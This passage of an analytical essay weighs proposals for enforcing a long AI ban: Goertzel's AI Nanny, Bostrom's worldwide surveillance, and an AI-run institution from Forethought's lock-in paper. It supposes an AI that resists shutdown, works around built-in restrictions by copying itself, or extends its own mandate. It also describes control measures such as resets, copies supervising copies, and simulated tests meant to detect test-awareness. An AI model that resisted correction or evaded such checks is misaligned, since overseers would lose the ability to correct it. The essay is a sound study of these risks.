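Goertzel's confidence also depended on the kind of AI he had in mind. He thought it would be fairly easy to turn an AI into a Nanny if it had explicitly written goals, as in OpenCog, a design he worked on. He conceded that it might be much harder with an AI modeled closely on the human brain, because its designers would have only a weak understanding of how it worked inside. Today's leading systems are not copies of the brain, but their developers face the same difficulty because the large neural networks they train contain no list of goals that they can read and edit. By Goertzel's own reasoning, the premise looks weaker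 now than in 2011.

### Handing over to a successor

The handover is the main protection against a permanent ban. It doesn't depend on a human keyholder, so nobody can steal the key or die without passing it on. But it is weaker than a sunset clause, which takes effect even if nobody acts. The Nanny would have to hand over control at the end of its term, and it could do so only if a more intelligent AI existed to receive it.

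For most of those 200 years, the Nanny would prevent anyone from building such an AI, because a more intelligent system is the clearest example of a technology that could threaten its ability to pursue its goals. But the handover is also one of its goals, and it would fail at that goal if it stopped every possible successor. Goertzel gave the goals no order of priority and no date on which the Nanny should switch from preventing successors to helping build one. If a successor took 15 years to design and test, the Nanny would have to relax the ban by year 185, which would make it easier for other groups to build something dangerous. A Nanny that put safety first might keep postponing the project, while one that put the deadline first might accept whatever was ready in year 199.

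The Nanny would also have to judge a mind superior to its own. When a critic asked how it would notice somebody building an AI smarter than itself, Goertzel compared it to a friendly, highly intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimps. The comparison holds as long as the builders are much less intelligent than the Nanny, but it would no longer fit once the successor was running, because the successor would be more intelligent than the Nanny.

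Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a proposal by the researcher Stuart Armstrong that might help. People would verify an AI slightly more capable than themselves, which would verify one slightly more capable than it, and so on up to a superintelligence. The Nanny could approve its successor in the same way, in small steps. However, Armstrong recognized that one system might misjudge a smarter one, or that communication might break down somewhere along the chain. And if the chain started with an enforcer whose goals were wrong, it would approve successors that shared its mistake.

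Goertzel's mandate does not prevent this, because it requires only that the successor be more intelligent. A faster version of the Nanny with the same goals would qualify. The handover could then happen on schedule and improve the enforcer's judgment while leaving every specification error in place.

Goertzel suggested that if the 200 years ended and nobody knew how to build a safe successor, the Nanny could be launched again for another couple of hundred years, perhaps with a more sophisticated condition for giving up control. This is sensible, but it makes the fixed term renewable, and he didn't say who would decide. If the Nanny decided, it would be extending its own mandate. For people to decide, they would need more power over the Nanny than the rest of the design gives them. They would also be deciding after two centuries in which machines had run much of their economy, when nobody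 had any experience of managing without them.

The mandate is ambiguous in the opposite case, where safe superintelligence becomes possible early. A critic asked what would happen if researchers learned to build it after only 20 years. Goertzel agreed that humanity would have to wait another 180, and recommended patience, since people would be living well in the meantime. But the goal he lists in the same article is to hand over *within* 200 years, which would permit a handover in year 21, so a Nanny would have to choose between the two readings.

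### Telling the Nanny that it is wrong

Before the handover, people could correct the Nanny only by persuading it or by disapproving strongly enough. Suppose that 30 years into its term it bans strong encryption, because messages it can't read make its surveillance less effective at preventing disasters. Hospitals would no longer be able to keep patients' records private, and dissidents would no longer be able to talk in confidence.

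Thoughtful people would object, and the Nanny would have to listen with an open mind, though it would decide who counted as thoughtful. It would only have to be open to the possibility that it is misinterpreting its goals. On a plain reading, it has interpreted them correctly, since encryption does make surveillance harder. The mistake is in a goal that protects the Nanny's own abilities and gives no weight to privacy. An honest and attentive Nanny could therefore hear every complaint, agree that the consequences were sad, and keep the ban on encryption.

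The rule against unpopular actions might work better. If a strong majority of people would have opposed the encryption ban, the Nanny should never have imposed it. But there would be no vote, so the Nanny would have to predict what people would think if they knew about the action beforehand. It would also be their main source of information about why the action was necessary. Goertzel didn't define a strong majority, so the Nanny might reasonably go ahead even if 60 percent objected. The rule might also allow a measure that ruined the lives of a tenth of humanity.

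The Nanny's strong inhibition against doing what a strong majority opposes could also block the handover. By year 200, people might be comfortable and frightened of any change, and a strong majority might oppose giving control to an AI that no one understood. The Nanny could then remain in power permanently, despite its mandate to step down, without anyone behaving badly.

If the designers instead realized they had left privacy out of the list and asked to add it, the Nanny's inhibition against changing its goals would work against them. Goertzel considered that inhibition a safeguard. Critics had asked why the Nanny wouldn't become a dictator, and he answered that the corrupting effect of power is a fact about human psychology, and that an AI built to pursue certain goals would have no reason to abandon them. He may be right, but the inhibition that keeps the Nanny from becoming selfish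 would also keep it from adding privacy to its goals.

GOLEM, another of Goertzel's designs, would also preserve any error in its original goal. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe it as accepting only those changes to itself that it predicts will serve that goal better. Goertzel argued that it would either keep the goals it started with or stop acting altogether.

The safeguard might also fail. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that an AI might treat a built-in restriction as an obstacle to its goals and look for a way around it, for instance by making a copy of itself without the restriction. A Nanny with a strong goal of ending disease might see the limit on how quickly it could become more intelligent as such an obstacle.

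The Nanny also might not let people switch it off, a problem that the off-switch game treats formally. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that AI systems will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. Goertzel replied that this argument was mainly evolutionary and applied to AIs competing with rivals of similar strength, which the Nanny would not have. But Sotala and Yampolskiy present a broader version, in which survival and extra resources are useful for almost any set of goals. On that view, the Nanny would have a motive to resist even without rivals. It couldn't abolish disease if its critics dismantled it, so it would have a reason to stop them even if they were right about encryption.

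### Goertzel's concession and his defense

Goertzel had heard much of this from people he discussed the idea with. One complaint was that nobody could specify the Nanny's goals precisely, that it might interpret them in ways its makers never intended, and that it wouldn't let anyone fix the mistake. Goertzel called this "a tough problem, without a perfect solution". He pointed to the openness mandate, but admitted that the Nanny might misinterpret that too and go on closed-mindedly misreading its other goals. When another critic asked what would happen if someone discovered a fatal flaw shortly after the launch, when it was too late to undo, Goertzel answered only "Oops."

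Goertzel suggested one precaution, getting a feel for how the Nanny behaved before giving it too much power. Trials would probably catch crude errors, such as mistaking a harmless business for a weapons laboratory. They would be less useful for errors that appear only when the Nanny has global power. A trial in one city, for example, wouldn't show whether the Nanny would ban encryption worldwide or how it would treat a successor.

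A secret override would let the developers correct the Nanny later. Goertzel thought they would have good reason not to install one, because anyone who suspected it existed might capture and torture them for the password. He preferred that an open, international and democratic community develop the Nanny, which would make a hidden override less likely. The same community could in principle hold a publicly known override, but it would face the same difficulties with thresholds and successors as the holders of Yudkowsky's unlock. Goertzel didn't explore that option.

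Goertzel's main defense was that the alternatives were worse. He granted that the Nanny was odious and risky, but asked critics to name a less odious plan that was still moderately realistic. This is the right test, but the answer depends partly on how the risk of a permanent error grows over a term as long as 200 years.

### How errors add up over 200 years

Suppose the Nanny has a 1 percent chance each year of making a serious error that nobody ever corrects. This figure is only an illustration, since nobody has any data on AI nannies. The chance of at least one such error in n years is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 63 percent after 100 years and 87 percent after 200. To keep the 200-year risk down to 10 percent, the designers would have to reduce the yearly risk to about one in 1,900.

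The formula holds only if the years are independent, meaning that the risk is 1 percent each year however well the Nanny has behaved so far. This is plausible for errors of judgment that arise from new situations, but it poorly describes specification errors, which exist from the first day. If the only source of error were a 30 percent chance that the designers had written a ruinous goal, the risk would be 30 percent whether the term lasted 20 years or 200.

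A mixture of good and bad designs falls in between. Suppose half of all possible Nannies would never make a serious error, and the other half would have a 2 percent chance of one each year. The average risk in the first year is still 1 percent, but the risk over 200 years is only about 49 percent, because the good half never fails. A long record without serious errors would then be evidence that people had built one of the good ones.

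The ability to undo errors changes the result more than any of this. If the chance of a serious error were still 1 percent a year, but people reversed nine out of ten, the chance of a permanent one would fall to 0.1 percent a year.

| Length of term | Chance of a permanent error if nobody can undo any | Chance if people undo nine in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 18% | 2% |
| 50 years | 39% | 5% |
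| 100 years | 63% | 10% |
| 200 years | 87% | 18% |

If people could eventually reverse every error, it would be more useful to ask how long each one lasted. If correction took five years on average, the world would spend about nine of the 200 years under a serious mistake. That would be very harmful, but the other 191 years would be free of such mistakes.

The same arithmetic can support Goertzel. If unsupervised technology carried a 2 percent chance of an irreversible catastrophe each year, the risk over 200 years would be 98 percent, slightly worse than the Nanny's 87 percent. But the comparison should include an enforcer that people can correct. A treaty organization might make serious errors much more often than the Nanny, say in 5 percent of years. If its members reversed 95 percent of those errors, the risk of a permanent one over 200 years would be about 39 percent, less than half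 the Nanny's. The treaty might also fail to stop someone from building a dangerous AI, and Goertzel's case for the Nanny depends on that risk being large.

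## Bostrom's worldwide surveillance against forbidden technology

Goertzel wanted an AI to monitor dangerous technology because he expected people to become less and less able to do so. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) describes what it might take for people to do it themselves. He imagines governments recording nearly everyone on Earth at all times, with AI software sorting the recordings and human officers deciding how to respond. People could notice the system's mistakes and, in principle, correct them, but whoever ran it would be well placed to stop others from doing so.

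### The hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been gray (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

Bostrom's main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Atomic bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard couldn't have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them the secret. Closing every physics department would have made the students wonder why, and some of them would have worked it out. In the version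 Bostrom considers optimistic, governments would probably have responded to the destruction of a few cities by confiscating glass and batteries, raiding homes and executing people on the spot for possessing these materials.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, it holds that if people keep developing technology, they will eventually gain abilities that would very probably lead to civilization's devastation, unless the world has moved far enough away from what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is his name for today's world order, and he gives it three features:

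- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing illegal things, even things that more than 99 percent of the population strongly oppose.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely. Many people pursue money, power or comfort, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

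Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity. But he deliberately set the threshold far short of extinction. He thinks that even people who are very suspicious of surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

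Some black ball technologies could lead to catastrophe even if nobody wanted mass destruction. If one state could destroy another's nuclear weapons without suffering retaliation, even peaceful governments might feel pressure to strike first. Bostrom thinks a race to superintelligence could create a similar problem, since the leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless.

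### Preventive policing and global governance

Bostrom argues that a general defense would require two capacities. The first is extremely effective preventive policing, which would let a state stop any individual or small group from doing something highly illegal, even if no punishment could deter them. The second is global governance strong enough to make states cooperate even when they have powerful reasons to cheat.

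Bostrom considers the alternatives to worldwide surveillance too weak as a general solution. Censorship fails because other people rediscover the secret. Changing people's motives barely helps, because a sufficiently destructive technology needs only a handful of users. He estimates that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would use such technologies to cause mass destruction, would reduce the risk by perhaps 5 or 10 percent. He doesn't think halting all technological research is realistic, but he would slow down especially dangerous work and speed up protective work.

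For advanced AI, global governance matters more than policing at first, because a coalition of states could enforce a ban mainly by inspecting data centers and chip factories. Enforcement would get harder with time. Bostrom's later paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), warns that a pause might last until dangerous models could run on consumer-grade hardware, which would make the technology ungovernable. An enforcer that still wanted to keep the ban would then have to watch individuals as well as data centers, which could require the kind of policing Bostrom describes.

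The world might need surveillance against a forbidden technology for a very long time. A vulnerability ends when defensive technology makes the danger tolerable, or when civilization loses the ability to cause it. If neither happens, Bostrom says, the world stays permanently vulnerable.

Bostrom expects the two capacities to make most continued scientific and technological development safe, because the authorities could stop people from misusing whatever scientists discovered. He doesn't propose them as a way to enforce a ban on research, but a government could use the same equipment to do that.

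### Constant monitoring of everyone

Bostrom illustrates preventive policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", named after an eighteenth-century design for a prison in which one guard could observe every inmate. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones that point in several directions. He chose the Orwellian name to remind readers how a government might use such a system. People may take the tag off only in places that have adequate sensors, which include most buildings and vehicles.

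The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI software classifies what the wearer is doing. The software also blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigator needs them. The authorities could see whatever people typed and read on their screens, so they wouldn't need to break anyone's encryption or impose the Nanny's hypothetical ban on it. Dissidents would be no better off than under that ban.

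Bostrom calculates that if the system's price fell to around $140 per person per year, governments could monitor the whole world for less than 1 percent of world GDP, or about $1.1 trillion a year for 8 billion people. He doesn't estimate what the system would actually cost. At $140 per person, he thinks it would plausibly save money even if it never prevented a catastrophe, because it could nearly eliminate many crimes and so reduce spending on police, courts and prisons.

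### How the system would handle false alarms

When the software detects something suspicious, it sends the recording to a monitoring station, where an officer watches and listens. The officer can speak to the wearer through the tag, ask for an explanation or a better view, and send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Arrests or other penalties follow only in the small fraction of cases where someone refuses to stop after repeated warnings. Software and human overseers also monitor the officers.

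Bostrom gives no error rates, but a rough calculation shows why the early steps have to be quick and gentle. Suppose the software wrongly flags each person once a year. If each review took ten minutes, the world would need about 740,000 full-time officers to clear the false alarms. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. At one in a million, the residual would be 8,000 people, and there would be a million false alarms for each of them. If officers wrongly passed one false alarm in a thousand to inspectors, the inspectors would still question 8 million innocent people a year.

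Bostrom also suggests that ordinary citizens could do some of the screening. The system would send an anonymized recording to 100 randomly chosen people and pass it to the authorities if at least 10 voted to investigate. How well this protects the innocent depends on how suspicious people are. If each citizen had a 5 percent chance of wrongly voting to investigate, and they judged independently, an innocent person would be referred about 3 percent of the time. If fear or prejudice raised each citizen's chance of error to 10 percent, an innocent person would be referred about 55 percent of the time.

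Bostrom's harshest passage is about preventive detention. Without universal monitoring, a state might jail anyone whom unreliable indicators gave a greater than 1 percent chance of attempting to destroy a city. Bostrom expects that the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter if a few great cities had already been ruined. He is predicting what frightened people would accept, and he adds that people on a watch list might be tagged instead of jailed.

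All these checks deal with errors of judgment. An officer enforcing an AI ban could call the owner of a room full of computers, learn that the computers were rendering an animated film, and close the case. But if the rule itself wrongly prohibited every room with that many computers, the officer would correctly confirm a violation.

### Bostrom's list of dangers

Bostrom concludes that there is a pro tanto reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, one that other considerations may outweigh. He doesn't say whether the world should build either capacity, all things considered. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks until late in the paper because he thinks they are already well known, and he warns readers not to conclude that he finds them weak.

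Bostrom lists serious drawbacks to surveillance and world government. Despotic governments could use surveillance to protect themselves from rebellion, and an intolerant majority could impose its views on everyone. People who thought everything they said was being recorded might stop saying anything unusual. A world government could become bureaucratic and drift from what the public wants, and if a harmful ideology or special interest captured it, there might be no further political progress. In a footnote, Bostrom adds that leaders with these powers might be more likely to make foolish decisions, which could increase the danger from new technology.

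He also suggests ways to make such a system safer. It could require permission from each of several independent parties before operating, and show each user only the information needed for a legitimate decision. Governments could also build the system in advance but leave it mostly unused until a danger appeared.

Bostrom's surveillance would stop unless enough parties agreed to continue it, so it would end by default if they died or fell out. This is an advantage over Yudkowsky's example, in which the machines that burned the world's chips would keep running until enough keyholders agreed to stop them. But Bostrom also thinks a new danger might leave only hours or days to respond. A government might then demand the power to act first and get permission later, and if the emergency lasted for decades, the exception would become the normal way of running the system.

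### Keeping the system to its purpose

Bostrom's argument supports reliably suppressing only acts that a very large majority strongly opposes. Almost everyone opposes blowing up a city, but far fewer people oppose training a large AI model, and those who do disagree about how large is too large. His argument therefore would not support an AI ban that covered ordinary programmers unless public opinion changed a great deal.

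The promised savings also depend on using the system against ordinary crime, so a finance ministry would have a reason to extend the monitoring beyond preventing catastrophes from the start. Bostrom describes how monitoring could similarly expand without an emergency. Companies would collect more data to target advertising, parents would want protection from child abusers, and authoritarian governments would want to suppress their opponents, until universal monitoring was only a small step away.

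Bostrom quotes a warning by Julian Sanchez, who imagines compulsory cameras in every home that the police may switch on only with a warrant. Even if officials obeyed the law for many years, Sanchez writes, such a system "would be difficult to dismantle" and would be a powerful weapon for anyone who later wanted to misuse it. Bostrom calls this risk "turnkey totalitarianism". Bostrom also acknowledges that people might discover design flaws only after the system was running, and that other governments might copy it without its democratic safeguards.

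### Permanent totalitarian rule

The most serious objection is that constant monitoring could make a totalitarian government impossible to remove. Opponents need to talk privately before they can organize, and officials who have lost faith in a regime need to find others who feel the same. Under the High-tech Panopticon, neither group could do so unseen. Rulers would still die, and their heirs might fight over the succession, but an institution run by AI might not have that weakness. If the surveillance state were a world government, there would also be no foreign governments to put pressure on it.

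Bostrom has two replies. The first is that if the alternative is a crash program in the middle of a crisis, a careful project begun in calmer times might reduce the risk of totalitarianism by preempting the crash program. That could be true, but the careful project would also leave a working system that a later crisis government could take over. The second is that preventing mass destruction might justify surveillance even if surveillance increased the risk of totalitarianism.

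Bostrom's threshold for devastation weakens that reply. A war that killed 15 percent of humanity would be the worst event in history, but the survivors could probably rebuild. A government that nobody could remove might last much longer than the damage from the war. Accepting that risk is easier to justify if the technology threatens extinction. Bostrom defines a separate version of the hypothesis for that case, but most of the 2019 paper uses the lower threshold.

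### What a unified government couldn't learn

Global governance would also remove some of the comparisons that reveal mistakes. Bostrom calls a world government a "single point of failure" and says it might never allow experiments that would show people a better way to live. His own scenarios would prohibit one of the most useful experiments, a state that doesn't monitor its citizens. If a single misused virus could kill billions, he writes, the world couldn't accept even one state that refused to do so, whether out of respect for freedom or because its constitution protected privacy. He compares such a state, however well governed otherwise, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

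Bostrom's argument requires states to cooperate only where the stakes are extreme, so they could still differ on taxes, schools and most other things. But every country would have to use the surveillance tags. If thirty years passed without an attack, supporters would credit the monitoring, opponents would say the danger had never been real, and there would be no unmonitored country to help settle the question.

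In November 2018, before the final version of Bostrom's paper appeared, the economist Robin Hanson wrote in a response titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that he had yet to see data showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage with guns, germs, computer hacking or anything else. He also cited a remark by Anders Sandberg, who had looked at the lethality of weapons over time and found no strong trend in the damage small actors could do. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that the world is already growing more vulnerable, but it doesn't refute Bostrom's hypothesis, since a single discovery could be a black ball even if no earlier trend pointed to it.

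Hanson also thought Bostrom should look for unfamiliar disadvantages of stronger government, not just unfamiliar advantages. He cited the legal maxim that "bad cases make bad law" and worried that existing institutions respond especially badly to extreme scenarios, giving the policy debate over nanotechnology as an example. The same worry applies to an AI ban, because its drafters would be writing rules for an event that has never happened.

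### Would a permanent ban be a catastrophe?

Even a humanely enforced ban could do enormous harm if it never ended. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe covers both extinction and "the permanent blighting of our future potential for realizing value". *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. In that scenario, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature it could achieve. A permanent AI ban would cause such stagnation if humanity couldn't reach maturity without advanced AI.

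Few people want the ban to last forever. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty with no time limit, yet seem to favor building superintelligence eventually. He worries that a brief moratorium could turn into a "de facto permaban", possibly without anyone deciding to make it permanent. He compares the process to a swimmer who always intends to enter the cold water in another minute. This could happen even if everyone were consistent. If the people in charge are always healthy and not very old, each generation may prefer to wait a few more decades, and by then a new generation will have its own reasons to wait.

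If one company pauses while it is ahead, the pause tends to end when a rival catches up. A tightly enforced global ban would leave no rival, so Bostrom thinks it is more likely to become permanent. He also thinks a government moratorium is more likely to last too long if it grows out of a political movement that stigmatizes the idea of superintelligence than if officials adopt it for practical reasons.

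In a 2026 paper, Bostrom estimates how delaying superintelligence would affect the life expectancy of people already alive. He assumes they have an average of 40 years left without it. If it went well and gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it immediately would therefore raise their life expectancy as long as the chance x that it killed everyone was below about 97 percent, the point at which (1 − x) × 1,400 equals 40.

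This compares launching now with never launching. When delay also makes AI safer, the simplest version of his model gives the best wait in years as

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

where p is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which safety research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence, here 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the risk starts at 50 percent and research removes a tenth of what remains each year, r is about 0.105 and the best wait is a little over nine years. If it starts at 20 percent, the best wait is about eight months. When the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch immediately.

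The calculations in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* count only the interests of people alive now, and Bostrom says they don't support any particular policy on their own. When he posted the paper on the forum LessWrong, one critic expected people to quote it as a general argument for speeding up AI. A reply in the discussion, apparently from Bostrom, said he wouldn't argue that counting only present people's interests is the correct moral view, only that it might be part of a more plausible one.

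The strongest reply to the case against a long ban is that future generations also count. They can still enjoy a future that arrives late, but extinction would end it for everyone. If civilization could flourish for a billion years, a 100-year delay would take up one ten-millionth of that time, and reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of 10 million years. For people alive today, however, a 100-year ban would be almost as bad as a permanent one, because at the death rate in Bostrom's model, about 92 percent of them would die before it ended.

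The reply depends on the ban ending. Let p be the chance of extinction without a ban, p′ the chance of extinction if people build superintelligence after a ban, and q the chance that the ban never ends. Give a good future a value of 1, extinction 0, and a permanently halted world s. The expected value is 1 − p without a ban and (1 − q)(1 − p′) + qs with one. The ban is better if q is less than (p − p′)/(1 − p′ − s). In the table, p′ is assumed to be 5 percent.

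| Risk of extinction without a ban | Highest acceptable chance of permanence if a halted world is worth nothing | Highest acceptable chance if it is worth a quarter of a good future |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 7% |
| 20% | 16% | 21% |
| 50% | 47% | 64% |
| 90% | 89% | any |

Someone who thinks extinction is 90 percent likely, as Yudkowsky roughly does, can accept a ban that will probably become permanent. For someone who puts the risk at 10 percent, even a one-in-ten chance that the ban never ends is too high. The second column also undervalues a halted world, where billions of people could still live good lives and a later generation might find a way to lift a ban that everyone had thought permanent.

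If a ban is poorly enforced, Bostrom expects AI development to continue in the least cooperative states and in secret programs, so the danger remains. Enforcing it through worldwide surveillance would reduce the chance that someone builds a dangerous AI during the ban, but would also remove the rivals and dissidents who might one day force the enforcers to end it.

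## An institution run by AI for a fixed purpose

Officials of a surveillance state grow old, retire and sometimes lose faith in it. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI could remove this weakness. Once AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, they think it will be feasible to build an institution that pursues almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Their examples include making sure that people revere a particular religion, keeping decisions democratic, and enforcing a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction. Such an institution could also enforce a ban on advanced AI.

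The AI they have in mind is only about as capable as people, and they suspect that a weaker one might be enough. Such an enforcer could stay within the limits of a ban on superintelligence, whereas Goertzel's Nanny would have needed an exemption.

They attach two large conditions. Somebody must first solve alignment for human-level AI, and a large majority of the world's economic and military powers must agree to set up the institution and give it the power to defend itself. Even then, they claim only that such an institution is feasible and say little about how likely anyone is to build it.

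### Storing the goal in a mind

A written rule doesn't cover cases its drafters never imagined. The Bible still influences the world, but nobody can ask its writers about dilemmas that new technology has created. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that founders could instead discuss difficult cases at length with an AI until it understood their goal, then save a copy of it in that state. Whenever a hard case came up, the institution would start the saved copy afresh, give it the facts and ask for a ruling. If scientists learned to make working digital copies of human brains, the founders could save copies of their own brains. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and ask them what the US Constitution meant.

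A stored judge would prevent many scope errors in an AI ban. For example, a rule against programs that outperform professionals would cover hospital software that finds tumors, but a judge that knew what the drafters feared could let the hospital keep it.

Specification errors are harder to correct, and the result depends on what the founders stored. Suppose they were the drafters who banned large networks and overlooked the danger from many small programs. A judge taught to prevent dangerous AI could learn of their mistake and change the rule, but one taught to prevent large networks would keep the rule even after learning of it. Storing the purpose allows this kind of correction but leaves much more to the judge's discretion. Founders who worried about an AI reinterpreting its instructions might prefer the narrower goal because they could check more easily whether the judge was following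 it.

### Protecting the stored goal from damage

Digital error correction protects stored information from random damage. In its simplest form, a computer keeps several copies of each bit, compares them regularly, and resets any copy that disagrees with the majority. The chance of damage hitting most copies at once falls exponentially with the number of copies, and more sophisticated codes need much less extra storage. Computers can protect calculations similarly by doing each step several times on different hardware and passing on the most common answer. This method requires errors to be independent. A fire can destroy every copy in a building, so the institution would also keep copies in many places.

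One reader asked how much extra storage it would take to preserve a petabyte (a million gigabytes) for a billion years. The reply, which the paper links to, used a failure rate for ordinary computer memory of about 1.5 errors per 100 billion bits per day. At that rate, an unprotected bit has a 0.4 percent chance of surviving the billion years. With three copies of every bit and daily error correction, the petabyte would still accumulate about two million errors. With five copies, the whole petabyte would have about a 99.99 percent chance of surviving intact.

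Protecting against accidents that destroy a whole site requires more copies. If each of five sites had a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing its data on any given day, and the institution replaced lost data within a day, there would be about a 99.96 percent chance that at least one site had working data at every point in the billion years. Keeping five copies at each of the five sites makes 25 copies, of which 24 are spares. The reader wondered whether a civilization that used 96 percent of its storage for spare copies would lose out to its competitors. The answer was that only a few crucial files, such as the minds of the main decision-makers, would need this much protection.

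### Keeping the working systems loyal

A stored judge stays the same because it does nothing between cases. But the AI systems that inspect data centers and hunt for smugglers have to keep learning, and what they learn might change their goals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call this value drift. People's values change with hunger, age, pressure from others and new arguments. If an AI's goals were entirely separate from its knowledge, they would be easy to protect. But if its goals are spread through its habits of thought, as they seem to be in people, it's hard to be confident that new experience will never shift them.

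So the institution would limit how much experience each system accumulated. It might reset an AI inspector to a thoroughly tested state after every assignment. For jobs that require long experience, less experienced copies would supervise the expert. For example, one AI might spend a long time on an engineering problem while copies that had spent much less time on it approved each new design. Several near-identical systems could also do the same task, so that a random fault in one would stand out. Militaries use a similar safeguard when they require two operators to launch a nuclear weapon.

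Supervisors would also test the systems in simulated crises. The testers would usually be at least as capable as the system being tested, so they would know which details might reveal that the crisis was simulated. Tools for reading an AI's internal computations could show whether it was trying to work out if it was in a test. Some of these practices would raise severe ethical problems if used on human minds, and AI systems might also have interests that matter morally.

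The hardest part is distinguishing drift from learning. One proposed test is to give a less-informed copy of the system an accurate summary of what the more experienced system now thinks. If the copy is confident that the system has abandoned a rule the copy never wanted broken, the institution treats the change as drift.

An AI inspector might study one prohibited type of AI for ten years and conclude that it is harmless. A fresh copy of the inspector then hears that the inspector wants to permit something the institution exists to prevent. The paper notes that a good decision can sound terrible if the summary leaves out crucial information, and suggests that the copy should need very strong grounds before deciding that the inspector is wrong. However, an institution that feared drift more than being wrong would probably set a lower standard, reset the inspector, and lose the ten years of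 evidence.

### The causes of change that would disappear

Governments have usually fallen or changed for reasons that would matter much less to such an institution. The most obvious is succession, which Bryan Caplan considers by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Anders Sandberg's analysis, also cited in *AGI and Lock-in*, suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both could be right, since most dictators may lose power for reasons other than aging, while the few who die in office are succeeded by people with different ideas. AI systems wouldn't age, and a copy could replace any that was destroyed.

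Some rebellions succeed because the army or the police join them or stand aside. If loyal AI did the work of soldiers, police and officials, it would be unlikely to switch sides. Without such help, a rebellion could succeed only if the regime were weak, but the authors assume an institution with overwhelming economic and military power.

Foreign intervention ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years and the Aztec empire after about a century, but a unified world would have no foreign powers to intervene.

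New technology has also changed what people value. The authors think that farming, which led larger groups to live close together, probably made people more accepting of hierarchy, and that the printing press helped Protestantism spread. They expect this kind of change to stop at technological maturity, because nothing major would be left to invent. They also doubt that any invention would let a powerless group overthrow a dominant coalition.

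A permanent AI ban would complicate this last part of the argument, because a world without advanced AI might take much longer to reach technological maturity, or never reach it. People would keep inventing drugs, weapons and new ways to communicate. The enforcer would have to cope with centuries of unforeseen developments while its understanding of AI stayed much the same, or else stop other inventions too.

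The institution could watch everyone, because its loyal systems would far outnumber the people and AIs that might oppose it. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it might need only enough surveillance to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival institution, or leaving to settle in space. Control of space may be more plausible than it sounds. In a Forethought podcast, researchers Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the US about 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and whether the US could use that lead to keep rivals out of space.

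The authors say the institution might also need to suppress ideas that could destabilize its AI systems. If it had chosen those systems for their stable goals rather than their abilities, better AI would threaten it, and it might need to suppress that too. The authors think it fairly likely that it would need to do neither. But an institution set up to enforce an AI ban would have to suppress better AI from the start, so it couldn't adopt the authors' more permissive version, in which other people could develop whatever AI they liked.

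### How error correction preserves a mistake

Suppose three copies of the stored judge vote on whether a building contains a forbidden laboratory, and each has a 1 percent chance of random corruption that would make it give the wrong answer. The majority is wrong if at least two copies are corrupt, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 percent. With five copies, the probability falls to about 0.001 percent.

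If the founders defined a forbidden laboratory wrongly, all three copies would have the same mistaken definition and give the same wrong answer unless some accident prevented it. If there is a 5 percent chance that the definition is wrong in a way that matters to this case, the total chance of a wrong ruling is about 5.9 percent with one copy, 5.03 percent with three and 5.001 percent with five. Adding copies brings the total closer to 5 percent but never below it.

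Error correction also prevents accidents from removing the mistake. Human institutions pass on their rules somewhat unreliably from one generation to the next, and bad rules sometimes disappear because nobody remembers what they were for. Suppose the AI-run institution renews its systems every 25 years, each copy has a 1 percent chance of random corruption at each renewal, and any corruption that wins the vote removes the mistaken rule.

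| Copies of the rule | Chance of losing it at each renewal | Average time before it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2,500 years |
| 3 | 0.03% | 84,000 years |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.5 million years |

This overstates the case for a single copy, because random changes to a rule usually make it worse. The same figures apply to good rules, so a society that had written a good ban would want the five copies. The founders would have to decide how many copies to make before they knew whether their rule was good.

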